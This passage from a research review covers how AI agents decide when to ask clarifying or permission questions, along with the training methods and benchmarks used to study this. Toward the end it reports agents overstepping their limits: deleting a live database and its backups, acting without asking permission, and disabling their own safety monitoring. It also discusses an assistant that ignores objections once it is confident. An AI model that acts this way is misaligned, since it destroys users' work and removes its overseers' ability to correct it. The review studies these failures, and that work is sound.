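| Maths: correct solutions | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: tokens written per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

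The prompted version sometimes asked unnecessary questions. The trained model's largest gain was in a judge's rating of interactivity, which rose from 46 to 92 on document tasks. This gain is weak evidence that the model asks better questions, because its training reward included a similar rating.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with models without this training. These figures cover the whole writing session, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model's questions.

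*CLEAT* later adapted this method to Qwen3-4B as a comparison for its own. On requests with missing information, the adapted method raised the share of correct answers from 38.7% to 44.8%, but the share in which the model resolved every gap rose only from 24.2% to 25.9%. Because the adaptation comes from a competing paper, it may understate how well the method can work. Still, a reward for the whole conversation doesn't identify which question helped, which could make it hard for a model to learn to ask about everything that is missing.

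### Rewarding each useful question

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on their tasks with hidden gaps, and rewarded it for its questions but not for completing the task. The model gained 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received the share of the gaps it had asked about, so asking about three out of four added 0.75.

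These values determine how sure the model has to be before it asks. In a task with four gaps, addressing a new gap earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end, or 0.55 in total, while a question that doesn't address one loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a new gap, since 0.15 × 0.55 roughly equals 0.85 × 0.1. A busy user would probably want a higher threshold.

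The reward can also rank agents differently from Ask-F1, the measure it is meant to improve. In a task with five gaps, an agent that asks ten questions and finds all five gaps gets a reward of 2.0 and an Ask-F1 of 67%, while an agent that asks five questions and finds four gets a reward of 1.9 and an Ask-F1 of 80%. The reward's ranking is better for these tasks, because an agent can't complete them while a gap remains.

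In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, keeping 30 tasks of each type for testing. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 points on software tasks. The models also completed more tasks, though the reward did not include task completion.

The model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it can't find out for itself. That may be right, but both sets of tasks used the same question tool and the same kind of simulated user, and nearly all the tasks were missing several pieces of information. A model could do better on both sets by learning that something is always missing. A test that included tasks with nothing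 missing would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

### Rewarding what the reply adds

A relevant question can still get a useless reply. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduce CIGAsk, a method that rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

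Here y* is the correct answer. The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. If they came from the model being trained, the reward for the same reply would change as the model changed.

In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (a tax figure), and a table gives different amounts for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the fixed copy gives the correct amount a probability of 0.4, and the reply "2019" raises this to 0.8. The gain is log 2, or about 0.69, which the method multiplies by 0.3 to give a reward of about 0.21. A vague question whose reply leaves the probability at 0.4 gets no reward. The formula would also reward a question that got the user to reveal the answer, so the simulated user's replies must not give it away.

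This reward can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no reply to measure. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. If the request is clear, it subtracts 0.3 for asking and adds nothing for not asking. Missing an ambiguity thus leaves the model 0.6 below the reward for the right decision, twice the 0.3 gap for asking an unnecessary question.

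Li, Wu and Meng tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on 1,952 questions about financial reports, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The answer score is F1, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prompted to ask or answer | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| 7B, trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| 3B, CIGAsk | 0.673 | 54% | 18% |
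| 7B, CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The model in the second row never asked a clarifying question, even though the example conversations it learned from contained them. Both parts of the CIGAsk reward improved the 7B model. Without the bonus for asking at the right time, it asked about far fewer ambiguous questions, and without the reward for useful replies, its answers after a clarifying question were less accurate.

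The larger model asked for clarification more often than the smaller one. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, which implies that the overall ask rate rose from about 24% with 3 billion parameters to 36% with 7 billion. The larger model missed only 13% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 46% for the smaller one. But by the same arithmetic, only 39% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous, barely more than the smaller model's 36%. Precision improved little, mostly because clear questions were so common that even a modest rate of false alarms produced many unnecessary requests for clarification.

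### Training a model to respond to the price of a question

All these rewards build in one view of how much a question should count against the model. A driver who is listening to a voice assistant and an office worker with a large screen may want different things. Berant and colleagues trained a single model that receives the price of questions and words as part of its input. The reward is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

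If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the model should ask it when α, the penalty for asking, is 2 but not when it is 20. The model can also avoid asking by giving an answer for each of several readings, but this takes more words.

During training, Gemma 2 9B talked to a simulated user under different prices. For each query and pair of prices, the researchers found the strategy with the highest average reward over all readings. They trained the model on the best conversations that followed it, then repeated the process twice with the improved model. They also gave the prices to two stronger Gemini models in a prompt, without training them. The table shows how often each model asked on AmbigQA:

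| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should, but adjusted less than the trained model did. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training, so it hadn't just memorized the three it was trained on.

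Gemini 3 Flash answered ambiguous questions much more accurately than the trained Gemma model (30.6 against 19.9) but earned a far lower average reward (−19.9 against 6.6), mostly because its answers were long. It listed several readings in about 60% of its responses, and at the highest penalty, 5 points per word, a 20-word answer loses 100 points. The reward comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model asks better questions.

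The trained model's averages also hide many mistakes on individual queries. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best strategy. The model made the right change in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on questions about financial reports. So a model can cut its ask rate by the right amount and still drop some questions it should have asked, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when its prompt described a busy executive. Real users also don't state a penalty for asking, and the researchers leave inferring one from people's choices or complaints to future work.

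### The same training at three model sizes

A question can get a helpful reply and still add nothing, if the model would have succeeded without it. *CLEAT* defines the value of asking about a missing detail z as

g(z) = E[result after asking about z] − E[result if the model continues on its own]

To estimate the difference a question makes, the researchers return to the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden wishes, and let the model finish the task five times. In two runs the model continues on its own, though it may still ask questions. In two it asks a promising question, and in one it asks a different question. The results train both the model and a small predictor that estimates which questions are worth asking.

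The predictor has to keep learning, because the value of a question changes as the model gets better at guessing and at using answers. Freezing the predictor while the model was still learning lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points on six tests.

Selecting questions by how much the answers would reveal about the user's wishes led to worse scores on all six tests than selecting them by their effect on results. On airline and telecom customer service, it did worse than no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the job.

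They applied the method to Qwen3 models of three sizes. The table shows the results on requests with missing information. "All gaps resolved" is the percentage of requests in which the model obtained every missing detail before answering. "Results only" means ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only how the conversation turns out.

| Model | Correct, untrained | Correct, CLEAT | All gaps resolved, untrained | All gaps resolved, results only | All gaps resolved, CLEAT |
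|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 36.9 | 24.5 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.7 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 24.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 49.9 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 31.7 |

CLEAT helped models of every size. Without it, the largest model answered correctly 13 points more often than the smallest but resolved all the gaps only 2 points more often. Larger models made better use of the information they had but collected barely more of what was missing.

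With CLEAT, the 4-billion-parameter model resolved all the gaps more often than the 8-billion-parameter one. Each test was run three times, and the error ranges of the two results just overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that doubling the model's size brought no visible gain in coverage.

Coverage did rise with model size on a second set of requests, which contain false premises. One request asks for the correct order of some adjectives and wrongly states that the order depends on word length. From smallest to largest, the trained models corrected every false premise in 36%, 51% and 60% of these requests. The untrained models also improved with size. Larger models contain more factual knowledge, which probably helps them detect false premises more than it helps them detect omissions.

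Training sometimes made more difference than size. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and no CLEAT training correctly chose whether to ask or proceed 66%, 67% and 70% of the time. With CLEAT training, the 4-billion-parameter model did so 84% of the time. It asked questions about 86% of the vague instructions, and its questions recovered 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance, compared with 54% before training. Size mattered more in a puzzle game where the player must work out an explanation. There, the 14-billion-parameter model without CLEAT training scored 50, while the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.

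In one maths problem, the trained model had to find an odd number t below 23 such that t × (t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain number, which was not given. The model asked for the missing number, learned that it was 23, and found the answer, 17. Models trained with two other methods assumed a number and solved the wrong problem.

### Simulated users and known gaps

Each method relies on information that a developer rarely has about real conversations:

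| Method | Largest model trained | What the training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging questions by final answers (Zhang, Knox and Choi) | 8 billion parameters | The answers that different users want |
| CollabLLM | 8 billion | A goal and a way to score the result |
| Rewards per question (Trinh and colleagues) | 32 billion | A list of all the gaps |
| CIGAsk | 7 billion | The correct answer and a label for ambiguity |
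| Prices for questions (Berant and colleagues) | 9 billion | All readings and their answers |
| CLEAT | 8 billion | A user who can replay a conversation from the same point |

A list of known gaps makes the reward easy to calculate but limits what the model can learn. If an agent asks about a real problem that the list omits, Trinh and colleagues' reward counts the question as wasted. Flawed labels cause a similar problem. Berant and colleagues found so many implausible readings in AmbigQA that they used another model to filter the questions before training.

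Simulated users are hard to avoid because real people wouldn't answer the same question five times so that a program could compare the outcomes. But simulated users reply promptly and usually know exactly what they want. A model trained with them may not learn what to do when a person says only that the plan is wrong, as people often did in tests of planning agents. It may also overestimate how patient people are. Berant and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their simulated user with a different model, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on how one particular model responds, but doesn't show that it works with people. Wu and colleagues' study with 201 writers is the only one of these six that tested the trained model on real users.

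*CLEAT* also restricts the questions. A separate model lists up to six missing details, and a template turns the chosen one into a question such as "Could you tell me: the travel date?" Choosing from a short list is easier than thinking of the right question, and part of the gain came from having the list. But a model trained only on results and given the same list decided correctly whether to ask 70% of the time, well below *CLEAT*'s 84%.

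None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model. Such a model might gain less from this training, because its developer may already have rewarded good questions, or more, because it can make better use of the replies. The experiments do show that training can make a model much better at asking questions without making it larger.

### What developers say they want

Developers also publish rules on when their models should ask. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told models to ask rather than guess when a request was markedly unclear and a user was there to reply. If the output went to a program instead of a person, the default was not to ask. A 2025 revision added that an agent should act within a scope shared with the user, which includes when to pause for clarification or approval.

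Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working during long tasks, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. For example, Claude could ask a question and continue in the meantime, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful before a destructive action, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

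Both companies' rules resemble the value-of-information calculation, but they describe intended behavior. In tests, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became only slightly more careful when a mistake could do widespread damage.

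## Whether answering questions takes less human time as models improve

In everyday use, people give better models harder work, whereas tests can give old and new models the same tasks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence of how harder work affects questions, based on about 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but that increase was smaller.

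These were the most common reasons on each side, according to a classification by Claude:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
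| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request. Far more often, it stopped to have the user choose between several ways to do the job. Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, and a well-aimed question might have prevented some of them. Anthropic warns that the agent may also have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

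Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better model could explain the drop, but so could the staff's four extra months of practice or possible changes in their tasks and the product. Practice clearly matters among Claude Code's users in general. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

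The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also suggest that model capability was not the only cause. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, but Anthropic would have expected jumps at each new release if better models alone had caused it.

Interventions also include times when a user stops the agent to correct it without having been asked anything, so interventions can fall while clarifying questions rise. The figures don't show how long each intervention took.

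Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took about ten actions per prompt. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study does not report the number of clarifying questions, but if that division lasts, most of the questions worth asking will be about goals and approaches, and few about file names or commands.

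The work changed over those seven months. The share of sessions for fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. The number of actions per prompt also varied with the user's expertise, from about five for people the classifier rated as novices to about twelve for those it rated as experts. An increase in actions per prompt may therefore be due to users learning to give better instructions.

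In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic reports that the model raises concerns about potentially harmful requests earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did, for instance by asking what something is for before starting to make it. This is a change in when the model asks, and such questions mainly protect people other than the user.

### Human time per task and per hour of work

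Questions take up time, but so do wrong guesses, because the user has to find and repair them. The expected human time for a task is

T = n × t + g × e × L

Here n is the number of questions, t is the time it takes to answer one, g is the number of gaps the agent fills by guessing, e is the probability that a guess is wrong, and L is the time the user spends repairing a wrong guess. The formula leaves out damage that nobody can repair.

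Suppose that an old model handles tasks that would take a skilled person one hour, and a new model handles tasks that would take ten. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Old model, one-hour task | New model, ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3 | 10 |
| Time spent answering, at 4 minutes each | 12 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Gaps filled by guessing | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that a guess is wrong | 20% | 20% |
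| Time to repair a wrong guess | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Expected repair time | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Human time per task | 18 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Human time per hour of work done | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |

The new model takes more than five times as much of the user's time per task, but little more than half as much per hour of work. So a user who hands over one task a day will spend more time on it than before.

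The advantage also depends on how long the answers take. A question that comes late in a long job may require the user to read what the agent has done so far. If each answer to the new model took 12 minutes instead of 4, the user would spend as much time answering questions per hour of work as with the old one.

The new model in the example also asks too few questions. Guessing was reasonable for the old model because a guess led to 20% × 15 = 3 minutes of repairs on average, while a question took 4 minutes to answer. On the longer task, the same guess leads to 12 minutes of repairs on average. Asking about the remaining five gaps would add 20 minutes of answers and save 60 minutes of repairs, lowering the total from 100 minutes to 60. Longer tasks can therefore make small doubts worth asking about.

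Better prediction of what the user wants has the opposite effect. If only 5% of the new model's guesses were wrong, each guess would lead to an average of 3 minutes of repairs, and the model should go back to guessing. An improved model should ask fewer questions per task if its accuracy about the user grows faster than the damage a mistake can do, and more if the damage grows faster. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra took up less than half as much of users' attention as GPT-4.1 on the same tasks.

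Data from Anthropic's developer interface are consistent with the difference between the two totals. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A complex task can require many more actions, so people may spend more total time on it even though they take part in a smaller share of them. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

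People may also hand over more work when each hour of it takes less time to supervise. Someone who did nothing but answer questions for eight hours could keep up with 40 of the old model's tasks, or 40 hours of work. With the new model, they could keep up with 12 tasks, or 120 hours of work. They would get three times as much done but still spend the whole day answering questions.

### Asking less and deferring well

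A model may ask fewer questions because it has learned to predict the user's answers, because it is overconfident, or because it gives the user's view less weight. Suppose three agents are each told to free up space in a shared folder, and each finds a colleague's old drafts and decides what to do with them without asking the user. The first correctly predicts that the user wants to keep the drafts and leaves them alone. The second is overconfident and deletes them in the mistaken belief that nobody wants them. The third expects the user to object but deletes them anyway, because it gives the user's view too little weight and the task was to free up space.

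Counting questions can't distinguish these cases. A better test would have the model write down the answer it expects from the user, then compare that prediction with the user's real answer and with what the model does. Confident predictions that turn out wrong suggest overconfidence. If the model acts against a correct prediction, more knowledge about the user won't help.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) made a related comparison but did not ask models for predictions. Ten models read short scenarios with a proposed action, such as deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They also attempted 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, using tools. Every model asked the user less often when doing the task than when judging it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its task attempts with a question.

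This could mean that models give less weight to the user's approval once they are working. But in the second setting the models also had to come up with the action themselves, and the instructions didn't mention permission, so they may not have considered it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

#### The case that a good assistant asks only what matters

Assistance games are a mathematical model of how a machine could help someone whose wishes it doesn't fully know. As *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes them, an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain about it. The user's actions are evidence about that function. Asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions, and the value-of-information rule applies to it.

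*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) contrasts this with a machine that learns what a person wants before it starts to act. In one example, a robot is making an apple pie with apples that may have worms, and it doesn't know whether the person would want bad apples in the trash or the compost. A robot that has to finish learning before it cooks must ask in advance. An assistant can look at the apples first and ask only if it finds worms.

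The savings grow with the number of things that could go wrong. If a job has 20 possible surprises, each with a 10% chance of happening, a robot that asks about all of them in advance asks 20 questions, while one that waits for a surprise to happen before asking about it asks two on average. By this reasoning, an assistant that asks fewer questions over time may be doing what it should, because it has learned the person's habits and doesn't ask about things that never come up. The argument assumes that the person is available when a surprise occurs. If they have gone to bed, asking about the most likely surprises earlier would have been better.

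Assistance games also give the assistant a reason to accept correction. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the user if the assistant has understood them and −10 if it hasn't, and the assistant believes with probability p that it has. If the user checks the action first and vetoes it when it's bad, the expected value is 10p. If the assistant acts without checking, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p). The incentive to let the user check is the difference:

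10p − [10p − 10(1 − p)] = 10(1 − p)

At 60% confidence, this incentive is 4 points. At 99%, it is 0.1, so even a slight inconvenience to the user outweighs it.

### The problem of fully updated deference

An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from people. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an argument by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, against the research program of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley.

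If the assistant has learned the right thing, the user loses little. The objection is about an assistant whose designers made a mistake in defining what it should learn. The 2022 essay describes an AI whose designers believe it pursues human preferences, but whose actual goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. Because it isn't sure which color that is, it would have a good reason to ask people about colors. Its questions might be clear and well timed, but it would have no reason to listen when people objected to the paperclips.

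The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose an assistant that orders office supplies assumes its user cares only about price, quality and delivery time, when the user also cares about how suppliers treat their workers. After fifty orders, the assistant may be 99% confident in each choice even though the user would approve only 70% of them. With the values above, ordering without checking is worth 4 points per order on average, and checking first would be worth 7. But the assistant estimates that checking would add only 0.1 points, so it doesn't ask. If the user complains about a supplier, the assistant may conclude that the user cares more about quality than it thought, because that is the closest explanation among those it considers.

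A model can also know what people want without being motivated to provide it. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a forum post that restates the objection, points out that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn people's true preferences, because knowing them helps it pursue other goals. Good predictions and few questions are therefore weak evidence that a model is motivated to do what the user wants.

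#### Replies to the objection

Supporters of assistance games can reply that a machine does no harm when it stops consulting people if it has learned what they want. The critics can accept this, because they worry about a machine that has learned the wrong thing and can't detect the mistake.

A better reply is that the assistant may never finish learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies repeated interactions in which the human sees a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which sees only the human's actions. If that state keeps changing, as a user's plans and circumstances do, the human's input stays useful however much the assistant has already observed. For example, an assistant that has managed a user's calendar for ten years still can't know that the user has just quarreled with someone it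 is about to invite.

This keeps the assistant asking questions, but only about things it already treats as uncertain. The paperclip machine would also keep asking forever if people's favorite color changed every year.

Designers could instead make the assistant keep some doubt about its overall understanding of the user. Ren and colleagues' robots had a similar feature, the answer choice "an option not listed here". If the assistant that orders office supplies always reserved a 5% chance that it had misunderstood the user in some way it couldn't describe, its incentive to check would never fall below half a point per order. But designers would have to decide what counts as evidence of such a misunderstanding, and they could get that wrong too. The reserved doubt also makes the assistant ask more than its track record seems to justify, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions has a reason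 to remove it.

An assistant can also defer to a person because a rule requires it, rather than because it is unsure. A bank clerk who is certain that a customer would approve a transfer still needs the customer's signature. Under such a rule, the assistant has to ask however well it can predict the answer. One difficulty is that it must recognize which decisions the rule covers.

### Questions about permission

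A preference question is about which result the user wants. A permission question is about whether the agent may go ahead, and it can arise even when the agent knows every relevant fact. Pochampally gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this, but deleting it permanently may go further than the user intended. An agent that doesn't know which of two files called "final_report.pdf" the user means may be able to find out by searching, but searching won't give it permission to act.

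More capable models were not clearly better at recognizing this boundary. Three computer science students labeled 156 scenarios, and the table compares the models' judgments with the majority label. "Held back" means the model asked, requested a fact or refused.

| Model | Acted when the students would have held back | Held back when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
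| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash acted more readily than the cheaper models in their families, both when the students agreed and when they didn't, so the models differed more in how readily they acted than in how well they judged when to act. The GPT-OSS pair was the only one in which the larger model made fewer mistakes of both kinds, and the difference was small. Sol asked more questions than Luna in the tests by Huang and colleagues, so a model can ask for missing information more readily and still ask for permission less readily.

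These labels are a rough standard, because the students often disagreed with each other. A rule that only searched for certain words matched the labels more often than eight of the ten models did, though Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios. Rewording the question also changed how often a model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B.

Models did far better when someone had written down what required approval. Three of them then chose correctly between acting and asking in 97% to 100% of cases, averaged over the two kinds of case. A user might save time by stating a rule once instead of answering the same permission question every day. But the rules in this test needed little interpretation, and the agents that Huang and colleagues tested often broke ambiguous restrictions without asking.

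#### When the request doesn't say how far to go

UnderSpecBench, the test in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measures what agents do when no one has clearly stated the limits on their actions. In one of the incidents that motivated it, at the company PocketOS in 2026, an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

The test words each request, for instance to delete old branches of code or roll back a release, in 32 ways. The researchers switched off the prompts that normally ask a user to confirm each action, so only the agent's own questions could prevent a mistake. An agent "overstepped" if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The table gives shares of all runs:

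| Model and harness | Asked | Acted safely | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

The study's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

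DeepSeek almost never asked questions, and it had both the most safe successes and the most violations. A test that counted only completed tasks would have favored it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode but committed violations just as often. The additional questions seem to have replaced safe actions and harmless dry runs rather than violations.

The agents mostly asked when they didn't know which object the user meant. They had good reason to ask, because when they acted, they succeeded safely in 68% of runs with a precisely named target but only 9% with the vaguest description. Agents acted in 64.0% of runs when the request warned that a mistake could spread to shared or live systems, and in 65.5% when it didn't. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while danger doesn't point to a missing fact.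 An agent that asks questions only to get information would therefore miss many cases where it needs permission.

When Pochampally's models judged proposed actions, making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which they chose to act by 17 to 63 points. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that agents apply less caution while working than they show when judging proposed actions. UnderSpecBench tested small or inexpensive models from 2025 and early 2026, with no larger models from the same families for comparison, so it can't show whether greater capability would help.

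According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring and then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

#### The time that permission prompts take

Software can force an agent to ask before every risky command, but the user then has to read every prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Prompts approved that often can still save time overall. If each takes five seconds to answer and 3% of them stop a mistake, they save time when the average mistake would take more than about three minutes to repair.

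The larger problem is that people stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with code they care about. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. That change reduces the number of permission questions whichever model is running, so a later fall in Claude Code's prompts would be weak evidence about capability.

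As users' attention fades, each prompt becomes less useful, but they still have to answer it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. If users detect 17% of the dangerous commands, they spend about eight hours answering prompts for each one they catch. If they detect 5%, they spend about 28 hours.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presented for approval. Plans probably contain more to disagree with than single commands do, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, an agent can get several decisions at once by presenting a plan to a user who actually reads it. Plan approval can replace the smaller prompts only if the agent predicts which steps will need permission, includes them in the plan, and asks again if it later has to go beyond what was approved.
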